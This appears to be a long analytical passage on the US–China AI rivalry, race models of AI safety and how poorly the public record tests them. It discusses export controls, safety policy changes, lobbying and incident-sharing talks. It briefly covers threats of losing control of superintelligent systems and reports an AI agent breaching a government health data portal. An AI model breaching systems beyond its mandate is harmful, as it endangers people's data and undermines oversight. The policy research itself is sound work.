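American policy on chip exports to China has also been inconsistent. The government tightened the rules in 2023. In 2025 it banned sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, then allowed them again, and that December Trump agreed to sales of the stronger H200. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening as a sign that Washington has not consistently chosen to race. In the latest change, on 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia,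 Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States.

DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, made many Americans doubt that the export controls worked. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science, and its price was about one twenty-seventh that of o1-preview. DeepSeek said training the underlying model cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, whereas an outside estimate for GPT-4 was $79 million. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent between 24 and 27 January. Taboga cautions that companies were reporting earnings at the time and that later analyses questioned DeepSeek's figures.

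Trump called R1 "a wake-up call for our industries", but Americans disagreed about what it meant for export controls. Some concluded that the controls had failed, or had even led Chinese engineers to do more with less. Dario Amodei argued in an essay that month, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that R1's cost was in line with the usual fall in prices and that the controls mattered more than ever. DeepSeek's founder had given this view some support in 2024, when he told a Chinese interviewer that his problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money.

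### Whether the United States took less care because of China

In race models with public information, a leader drops precautions when it discovers that a rival is close behind. DeepSeek's R1 showed the United States that China was close behind, and federal policy on AI safety did become looser in 2025.

| Date | Step | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes President Biden's 2023 order on AI | Developers of the most powerful models no longer have to report safety tests to the government |
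| 14 February 2025 | The UK's AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute | It drops bias and free speech, and keeps weapons, cyberattacks and crime |
| 3 June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | It keeps voluntary tests for national security risks, and gains the task of resisting burdensome foreign rules |
| 23 July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Agencies should weigh a state's AI rules when they award funds, but should also support research on controlling and evaluating AI |

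The dates are evidence against R1 as the main cause of these policy changes. Trump revoked Biden's order on the day DeepSeek released R1, before markets or politicians had reacted. His party had promised to do so in its July 2024 platform, partly because it thought the order imposed left-wing ideas. When the American institute changed its name, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The British government presented the renaming of its own institute as a matter of security and economic growth.

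Some of the damage to safety work had no plausible link with China. Rendall and colleagues cite a Vox report that the federal government lost most of its AI specialists when it dismissed recently hired staff in early 2025. A government trying to beat China would have wanted to keep those specialists.

Competition with China is a more credible motive for the Action Plan, which invokes the race throughout. Vice President Vance had already told other governments in Paris that February that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. But the plan still included some precautions. It called for the renamed American institute to test frontier models for security risks and for more research into how models work and how to control them.

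A comparison within Trump's second term is more informative, because the party in power stayed the same. Chinese models were at least as close to the frontier in mid-2026 as in early 2025, and Kimi K3 ranked third in the world when it came out that July. Yet the American government became more careful. It asked for time to assess GPT-5.6 before the public release, and in September Trump signed the voluntary accord with AI companies. If a small lead had made the government careless, the government should have remained careless. The growing number of accidents with AI agents explains the change better.

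Trump's language hardly softened at first. In mid-September, as Amodei and others called for slower development, he wrote that "we are leading China, and all others", and argued that a smart president was all the restraint AI needed. These statements are good evidence that the rivalry made him unwilling to slow companies down. They aren't evidence that he would otherwise have required any particular precaution, because he also objected to regulation on other grounds.

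### China's rules for AI services

China regulates public AI services more strictly than the United States does. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Under a technical standard from February 2024, developers are to check that a model refuses at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer. Since September 2025, services have also had to label AI-generated content.

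Much of China's AI regulation protects the Communist Party's control over information, and the 2023 rules require content to reflect "core socialist values". Those rules do not apply to models that companies use only internally, so they would not cover a dangerous model before its release. China's rules show that a government can burden its developers with regulation during a rivalry, but they are weak evidence that the government is careful about catastrophic risks.

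The most plausible case of China relaxing a precaution because of competition is a change officials made while drafting the 2023 rules. The April draft required companies to guarantee that their training data were true and accurate, but the July version required only that they take effective measures to improve the data. ChatGPT had come out the previous November, and Chinese companies were hurrying to catch up. However, the original requirement was probably impossible to meet, since nobody can verify billions of web pages, and the government also wanted to revive a weak economy. Without internal documents, there is no way to tell how much the American lead influenced the change.

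### How companies use the rivalry

American companies have repeatedly cited China when lobbying the federal government. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws and protect their right to train on copyrighted works. It warned that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers had free access to data and American ones did not. Two months later, according to The Washington Post, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. In 2023 he had suggested to the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models.

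Nvidia used the same rivalry to argue for fewer export controls. Jensen Huang, who headed the company until November 2026, wanted to sell chips to China, arguing that Chinese developers would otherwise build on Chinese hardware. Lutnick shared his position, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more hawkish. Anthropic, which sells no chips, supports strict controls. In August 2026 Zuckerberg praised policies that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

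Each company's position suits its own interests. Rendall and colleagues compare the lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and an interest in a tough policy exaggerated a foreign threat. But self-interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and a rule that bound only American developers could help Chinese ones.

Companies that cite China in good faith as a reason to oppose rules should welcome limits that also bind Chinese developers, or domestic rules that would barely slow them down, such as a duty to report accidents. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both calling for national rules and international coordination, so at least these two no longer treated China as a reason to have no rules.

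### The incident channel and the dialogue

American and Chinese officials discussed AI just before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls these talks the countries' first AI dialogue, although delegations had already met in Geneva in May 2024, during the Biden administration. On 25 September the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other of incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They match closely, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

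Neither Trump nor Xi offered to slow AI development. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Xi said that AI must always remain under human control.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each country would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. He thought the channel would likely be used if an AI agent broke into websites in either country. Australia had recently reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. On 17 November, two months after the announcement, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert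 Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Bessent had hoped for more a week earlier. He expected the countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rule. Bessent reported afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in any major military action. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had made a narrower but documented commitment to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

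On 20 November Trump said the problem with super intelligence is that "it may be too super". He said he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Earlier that week he had told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. WGCU links the change of tone to a series of technology outages in the United States, which had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director. This would fit the prediction that competitors show restraint when they perceive a high hazard, but so far Trump has only promised to negotiate.

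The dialogue is weakest at giving each country information about its rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, competitors can both hold back if each can quickly see whether the other is doing so. Through an incident channel, Washington would learn that a Chinese system had gone wrong, but not how capable China's unreleased models are or how fast its developers are training new ones. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that existing measures of its capability are imprecise. Shared testing methods would help, but only if each country let the other see some results.

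The November meetings also complicate the prediction that enmity makes competitors careless. The same administration tightened the chip rules and promised joint guardrails within a week. Bessent, one of the cabinet's hawks, is also the main public voice for the dialogue. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he argues that the United States needs its lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models and that an agreement on human control has "nothing to do with competition". A single number for enmity can't describe a government that badly wants to stay ahead but still values a rival's help against accidents that would hurt both.

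### The case for a national race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in June 2024. He argued in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would give whoever built it first overwhelming power, and that a dictatorship might use it to rule permanently. He concluded that the United States should compete hard, guard its laboratories against spies, and build up a lead. The lead would also help with safety, because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". If a model turned out to be dangerous, the leader could pause for some months to work on it and still be first. The United States could then use its lead to organise an international safety regime.

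In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips. If China could not get them, he thought, the United States and its allies might hold a temporary lead and turn it into a lasting one. If China could get them, both countries would have such AI, and he feared that China would put more of its talent and money into military uses.

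Race models support part of this strategy. In the public-information version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a longer lead can take more precautions. Controls that slow the follower lengthen the lead without requiring the leader to cut its own precautions, so they are the most defensible part of the strategy.

The argument still depends on the leader using its lead for safety work. No American law or policy, including the Action Plan, commits the government to that. The lead is also short. If it roughly equals the four-month gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, many of them Chinese, using all of it would allow only about four months of safety work.

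### The case against

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race: the United States might lose, the race might lead to war, and humanity might lose control of the resulting systems. Racing leaves less time for safety research, encourages secrecy, and makes it harder for the two countries to work together on safety. They also question Aschenbrenner's plan, which would work only if China watched its rival approach overwhelming power without attacking first. China would then have to accept American terms, or the United States would have to disarm it without unacceptable losses. The plan also requires the American government to care about safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that it does. An American monopoly could also help a dictator at home.

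They do not claim that a preventive attack is likely. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and their leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is close. The danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a point of conflict between the two countries.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions that make superintelligence worth racing for also make the race extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner decisive power, rivals have every reason to sabotage or attack the leader, and an uncontrolled system would be just as powerful. They describe the race as a trust problem in which each side would rather hold back if it could be sure of the other, as is also true of the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

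In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that officials might tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind, as some Cold War politicians preferred nuclear war to a communist victory. Such a preference would put enmity close to its maximum. But this is a forecast, and no government is known to have made this choice about AI.

Armstrong and colleagues' formula helps to show what the two sides disagree about. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the follower's enmity, which determines how badly the follower wants to overtake. In an invented example, if the lead is 0.2 and China's enmity is 0.5, the American leader's safety level is 0.4. If new controls lengthen the lead to 0.3 but double China's enmity to 1, the safety level falls to 0.3. A policy that lengthens the lead therefore makes the race safer only if the lead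 grows by a larger factor than the rival's enmity does.

Nobody can measure either factor well, but China's reactions to the chip controls give some indication. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the rule of 16 November. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, Xi still gave Trump a rare welcome at the airport, and one economist thought Beijing mainly wanted to stop the controls from multiplying. The controls had not ended cooperation on AI either, and the Chinese account of the meeting promised more. So far, the controls have provoked less open hostility than critics of racing feared.

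US export controls may have provoked China to build its own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because they were trying to develop a domestic supply, though he thought they were "probably many years behind". If they catch up, the United States would lose both its lead in chips and its means of slowing China down.

### Whether talk of a race can start one

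Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that the language of a race is dangerous even when nobody is racing. Such language makes cooperation look naive and discussion of safety look like delay, and it can bring about the race it describes. If American politicians say that China is racing, Chinese leaders may conclude that the United States is about to race and prepare to keep up. Americans then take those preparations as proof that China is racing. The missile gap was partly a case of this, since the United States built missiles in response to a Soviet lead that did not exist.

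To show that American talk of an AI race has spurred China on, one would need a Chinese decision that came after the talk, went beyond what China already planned, and was made at least partly because of the talk. Each known decision fails at least one of these conditions. China's 2017 plan described AI as a new focus of international competition, but it came well before most of the American talk. It followed the victories of DeepMind's AlphaGo program over the world's best players of Go, a board game with great prestige in China. China set up a large state fund for chips in 2014, eight years before the American controls on chip sales. It launched a much larger one in 2024, and the controls probably contributed to its size, but China would have had reason to respond to them even if no American had spoken of a race.

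The claim is more accurate for the United States, where politicians and companies do cite a race with China as a reason to reject rules. Such talk can make one country hurry even if the other isn't racing toward the same goal.

A clearer sign in China would be a shift towards secrecy. If Beijing stopped its developers from publishing their models, or moved their best researchers into a closed state project aimed at AGI, it would be acting more like the rival that Americans describe. Official documents that justified the shift by citing American plans for dominance would support Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument. If the shift came only after a Chinese developer had taken the lead, a simpler explanation would be that China now had technology worth keeping secret.

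## Why the record is a weak test of the models

Google's release of Bard is the only documented case with strong evidence that a rival made a frontier developer take less care. This could mean that racing is rare, but the public record would probably look much the same if racing were common, because outsiders can't see most of what race models describe.

### What testing time measures

Race models make predictions about a developer's safety level, which nobody outside the company observes. Testing time is the usual substitute, because journalists can ask about it and compare it across AI models. Automated tests, smaller changes between one AI model and the next, and less care by the developer can all shorten testing, but race models predict only the last of these.

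OpenAI's reasoning model o3, for example, was one of the models that testers had only days to examine. The Decoder reports that sources blamed the short testing period on a wish to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. According to Windows Central, testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months. If o3 had capabilities that were equally hard to find, a few days of tests would probably have missed them. But GPT-4's testers were looking for the first time, and later testers who knew what to look for could check for the same capabilities much faster.

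The amount of work done in a week of testing can also change. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work. If safety staff get as much help from agents, they could do as much testing in a week as they used to do in a month.

Pressure from rivals is also hard to measure. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studies AI governance, defines competitive pressure as how steeply a competitor's chance of winning rises with its investment. If luck decides the contest, or one side is far ahead, extra investment changes little and the pressure is low. Two companies 0.3 points apart on a capability index may therefore be under strong pressure, or under very little if their customers would stay with them anyway.

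### No industry without rivals

No frontier developer has worked without rivals or under a rule that bound them all, so nobody can observe how much care one would take in either situation. The closest comparison is Google before ChatGPT, when the company kept its chatbots from most of the public. But ChatGPT's success both put pressure on Google and gave it information about how people would react to a chatbot that makes mistakes.

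The model by Choi and colleagues includes this kind of learning. Two firms can each deploy a new technology in the first of two periods, or wait and run trials that give imperfect evidence of whether it is safe. If one firm deploys early, everyone learns whether its technology is safe. The more alike the two technologies are, the more the other firm learns about its own. A follower may have good reason to test less after a rival's launch because it has seen a similar product do little harm. Shorter testing could therefore reflect either learning or racing, and launch dates and testing times alone don't show which. In Google's case, the evidence for racing is stronger because a manager explicitly proposed lower standards to speed up releases.

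Even complete knowledge of the industry would not give a single figure for how much of the danger comes from rivalry. In Gan's model, firms hurry partly to win a commercial prize and partly because each bears only a share of the hazard it adds. If the chance of disaster at full speed is 25 percent, removing the competition for the prize first closes 69 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. Removing it after firms have been made to bear the whole hazard closes only about 19 percent. The order matters because the two causes amplify each other. With three firms, each counts only a third of the hazard, so the prize weighs three times as much in its decision.

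### More rivals and more dangerous models

Between 2023 and 2026 the number of developers near the frontier grew, and their models became capable of much more harm. A more dangerous model needs more safety work even if its developer has no rivals. A company's safety work can therefore grow every year and still fall further behind what the company would do without competition.

For example, suppose that a developer without rivals would run 20 tests for dangerous abilities in 2023 and 60 in 2026, but with rivals it runs 20 in 2023 and 45 in 2026. In this invented case, the developer more than doubles its tests as rivals multiply, even though competition leads it to skip a quarter of the tests it would otherwise have run in 2026.

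In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same years, arguing that pressure to release new models has created powerful incentives to build better alignment tools, meaning methods for making models behave as intended. Competition could have this effect and still lead companies to skip tests that customers never notice, so a rise in total safety work would not show that companies are still running those tests.

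A good comparison would need companies that have equally dangerous models but face different amounts of competition. Such companies are hard to find at the frontier, because a developer becomes a close rival by building a model about as capable as the leader's.

### What leaks and what companies announce

When managers shorten a test, staff who wanted more time have a grievance and may contact a reporter, as some did after GPT-4o. Nobody has much reason to tell the press when managers quietly add two weeks of testing. Careless decisions therefore probably make up a larger share of the decisions in news reports than of all decisions, although many cuts to testing may still go unreported.

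Insiders may also overstate a rival's role. Arbel and Tokson warn that an arms race can give companies that neglect safety "a convenient alibi". A manager who wanted an early release for other reasons can blame a competitor, and staff may sincerely repeat that explanation.

Companies' announcements tend to err in the other direction. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. For each material change, such as a different threshold or a weaker obligation, Zhu asked whether a reader could learn of it from the company's account of the revision.

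Four of the revisions, all by xAI, came with no account of what changed. The other eight contained 392 material changes, and the companies did not identify 252 of them, or 64 percent, in their accounts. If mentioning the type of commitment that changed counts as identifying the change, the figure falls to 30 percent. On the stricter count, companies did not identify 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52 percent of those that strengthened one.

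One version of Google DeepMind's framework, for example, set a threshold for AI that accelerates research, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. The next version referred only to "historical rates", but the company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Zhu's exact percentages are uncertain. Language models helped with the first coding and did all the independent checks, and they often disagreed about whether an account had fully identified a change. Weakenings were still harder to find than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, but Zhu does not infer that companies meant to hide them. A weaker written promise does not prove that a company ran fewer tests.

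Companies may keep quiet about danger for strategic reasons. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, two laboratories each receive private warnings and decide whether to share them. A laboratory that receives a warning from its rival may suspect the rival of exaggerating the risk to slow it down, so even good evidence may not lead to joint action. The laboratories also set their thresholds for action too high because they fear losing their place in the race. If real companies behave like this, a lack of public warnings is weak evidence that they have seen nothing alarming.

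### What the absence of a catastrophe shows

The main danger in race models is a catastrophe, and none has happened. That would be strong evidence against a model only if the model predicted that an early catastrophe was likely.

In Gan's main scenario, three racing firms face a 75 percent chance of disaster over an 18-month takeoff period. Gan assumes that three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in the last three months, when the models are most capable. A 75 percent chance of disaster corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, so the chance of reaching month 15 safely is

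exp(−0.25 × ln 4) = 0.71

After 15 months without a disaster, the firms would still face a 65 percent chance of one in the remaining three months. A perfectly safe industry would be certain to reach month 15 without a disaster, so this record is only 1.4 times as likely in a safe industry as in this very dangerous one.

Smaller accidents, such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, are more frequent and therefore more informative. But they support race models only if competition made a developer careless.

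### A theory for every outcome

Even if outsiders could observe safety and pressure perfectly, they would still have to decide which model to test. Consider OpenAI's 11-day training pause in September 2026 and its single week of catastrophic-risk tests for GPT-4o in May 2024. Each of these three models can accommodate both:

| Model | A pause fits if | A rushed release fits if |
|---|---|---|
| One choice of safety level, with capability public | The lead is long or enmity is low | The lead is short and enmity is high |
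| Two periods in which to deploy | The developer hopes to learn from a rival's launch | Being first brings many more customers |
| Pacing along a safety threshold | The leader expects its rival to pace too | The developer is catching up, or expects its rival to race |

The top row describes the model by Armstrong and colleagues. OpenAI had no clear lead in September 2026, so the model predicts haste if OpenAI's enmity towards Anthropic was high and care if it was low, but nobody has measured that enmity.

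The middle row shows Choi and colleagues' model, where the result also depends on how likely the technology is to be unsafe. As that probability rises, firms first release too early, then hold back too much because each wants to learn from the other, and finally wait whether or not they are competing. In some cases, early release is one of several equilibria, and a firm rushes because it expects its rival to rush. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out".

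In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing and pacing are both possible when the hazard is in a middle range, but that only one of them is possible when it is outside that range. To test this, researchers would need to know how large each company believed the hazard was before it decided whether to slow down. If they infer that belief from the decision itself, the model will fit any decision the company made.

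Developers sometimes do things that a model does not include. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race? (2026)* asks whether self-interest could lead two states to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. The paper acknowledges that in its model each state decides only once, the race ends when one of them succeeds, and neither can put more effort into safety while development continues. But OpenAI and Anthropic did something close to that in 2026, when they paused their riskiest training and kept launching products.

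Arbel and Tokson object to a more basic assumption. They argue that competition in AI has no finish line, whereas many race models give a large prize to whoever finishes first. If they are right, it is unclear which event in the record should count as winning, and a failed prediction might mean only that the model did not apply.

### How large a cut twenty releases could reveal

Statistics could help separate a real pattern from chance, but there are few releases to study. As an invented example, suppose researchers obtain accurate testing times for 20 releases, ten that came close to a rival's release and ten that did not. In both groups, testing times have a standard deviation of 30 days because models differ in size, purpose and the problems testers find.

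If rivals lead developers to shorten their tests, the average should be lower for the ten releases close to a rival's. The standard error measures how much the difference between the two averages typically varies by chance:

30 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 13 days

Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the 5 percent significance level. For that, the effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error:

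2.8 × 13.4 ≈ 38 days

Rivals would therefore have to shorten testing by more than five weeks for this study to detect the cut reliably. If the true cut were two weeks, the study would find a significant difference less than one time in five. When it did, it would exaggerate the effect, because only an observed difference of about 26 days or more would be significant.

Detecting a two-week cut reliably would take about 144 releases. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 18 release dates between August 2025 and June 2026, so at that rate a study would need more than seven years of data. The calculation also treats the releases as independent, but several come from the same company and share its habits, so researchers might need even more. A study of 20 releases that found no difference would therefore not show that rivals have no effect.

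### Designs that would do better

Without internal data, researchers have to estimate much of what they need. *The Oracle's Gambit (2026)* applies a model of release decisions to five successive frontier models, including GPT-4o and o4-mini. The release model depends on how quickly each AI system succeeds at tasks in attacking and defending software. Nobody observes these rates directly, so a panel of language models estimated them from test results and system cards.

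Every member of the panel ran on GPT-5.1, so they may share the same errors. The paper finds that public release leads to a contest in which attackers and defenders keep pace, whereas a temporary gap in capability improves welfare. This is useful for exploring release policy, but it does not test whether having rivals makes developers careless.

Better tests are possible with the following data:

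| Design | Data needed | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Compare planned tests with completed tests | Dated plans, test logs, and the day staff learned of a rival's launch | Developers |
| Use surprise releases as shocks | Daily records of safety work at several companies | Developers, and outside testers for their own work |
| Compare developers before and after an audit law | Audit reports, safety frameworks and test records | Auditors, regulators and developers |
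| Examine internal decisions | Emails, board papers, and allocations of staff and chips | Developers, their boards, and courts or embedded evaluators with access |
| Register predictions in advance | A dated prediction and the data to check it | Researchers hold the prediction, developers most of the data |

If a developer fixes its testing plan before a rival's announcement, researchers can compare each release with its own plan, which removes much of the variation between models. In the invented example, if actual testing time differed from the plan with a standard deviation of only 8 days, researchers could detect a cut of about 10 days from the same 20 releases. An embedded evaluator could keep a sealed copy of the plan so that managers could not change it afterwards. The method would miss any pressure that had already led the developer to plan fewer tests.

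**Surprise releases.** Economists already use model releases to study share prices. Borri and colleagues compare firms whose shares rise most when AI use grows to firms whose shares rise least. Around releases by frontier developers, shares in the first group returned 1.7 percent more over five days, or 0.9 percent more after standard adjustments.

Taboga's study of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 shows that the effect of a release is hard to isolate. Investors took several days to react to R1, and the period chosen for Kimi K3 also included a wider fall in chip shares and renewed conflict between the United States and Iran.

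The same method could measure care if researchers had daily test records. They could compare testing at companies that were about to release a model at the time of the surprise with testing at companies that had no release planned. A fall in only the first group would be evidence of racing, unless the rival's model had also taught those companies something about safety. Testing changes more slowly than share prices, so the study would have to cover several weeks, and other news during that time could also affect testing.

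California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. When a large developer materially changes its safety framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu found that companies failed to identify 60 percent of material changes in three revisions before that date and 67 percent in five after it. Zhu draws no conclusion about the law's effect from so few revisions. The comparison also measures how well companies disclose changes, not how much care they take in developing AI.

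A law that required independent audits would give researchers better evidence. They could also test whether audits slow development by comparing companies that the law covers with similar ones it does not. Audits can slow development in Fudenberg and Koh's model but not in Gan's.

However, companies may influence which places adopt such laws, which would make the comparison less fair. Axios reports criticism of OpenAI for trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in states including Massachusetts. European regulators already have some of the necessary documents. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice must send each framework update to its AI Office within five business days, with an explanation of how and why the framework changed.

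Internal records are the best evidence of motive, because managers may discuss a rival when they decide whether to shorten a test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* quotes a policy that required Anthropic's leaders to send the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust their decision to deploy a model, the report on the model's capabilities, and any feedback from staff and outsiders. Documents like these from several releases could show whether reviewers wanted more time and why managers refused it.

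Courts can force a company to produce such records, as Musk's lawsuit did with OpenAI's early emails. But lawsuits usually follow a dispute or an injury, so the companies and periods they cover are not typical. Embedded evaluators could also examine ordinary releases, including those that managers chose to delay. This would help outside researchers only if companies agreed to let the evaluators publish their findings.

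Researchers should register their predictions before seeing the data, so that they cannot fit the predictions to the result. Fernández Domingos and Han did this for their race experiment, so readers can tell that its two main predictions failed.

Researchers could register the models' conflicting predictions about real releases. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that, at high enmity, a leader completes fewer of its planned tests when a rival closes the gap. Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts that the leader will keep to its plan if the hazard is high enough and an evaluator confirms that the rival is pacing. The researchers would have to decide in advance how to measure the gap, enmity and the perceived hazard, how many releases to include, and which result would count against each model.
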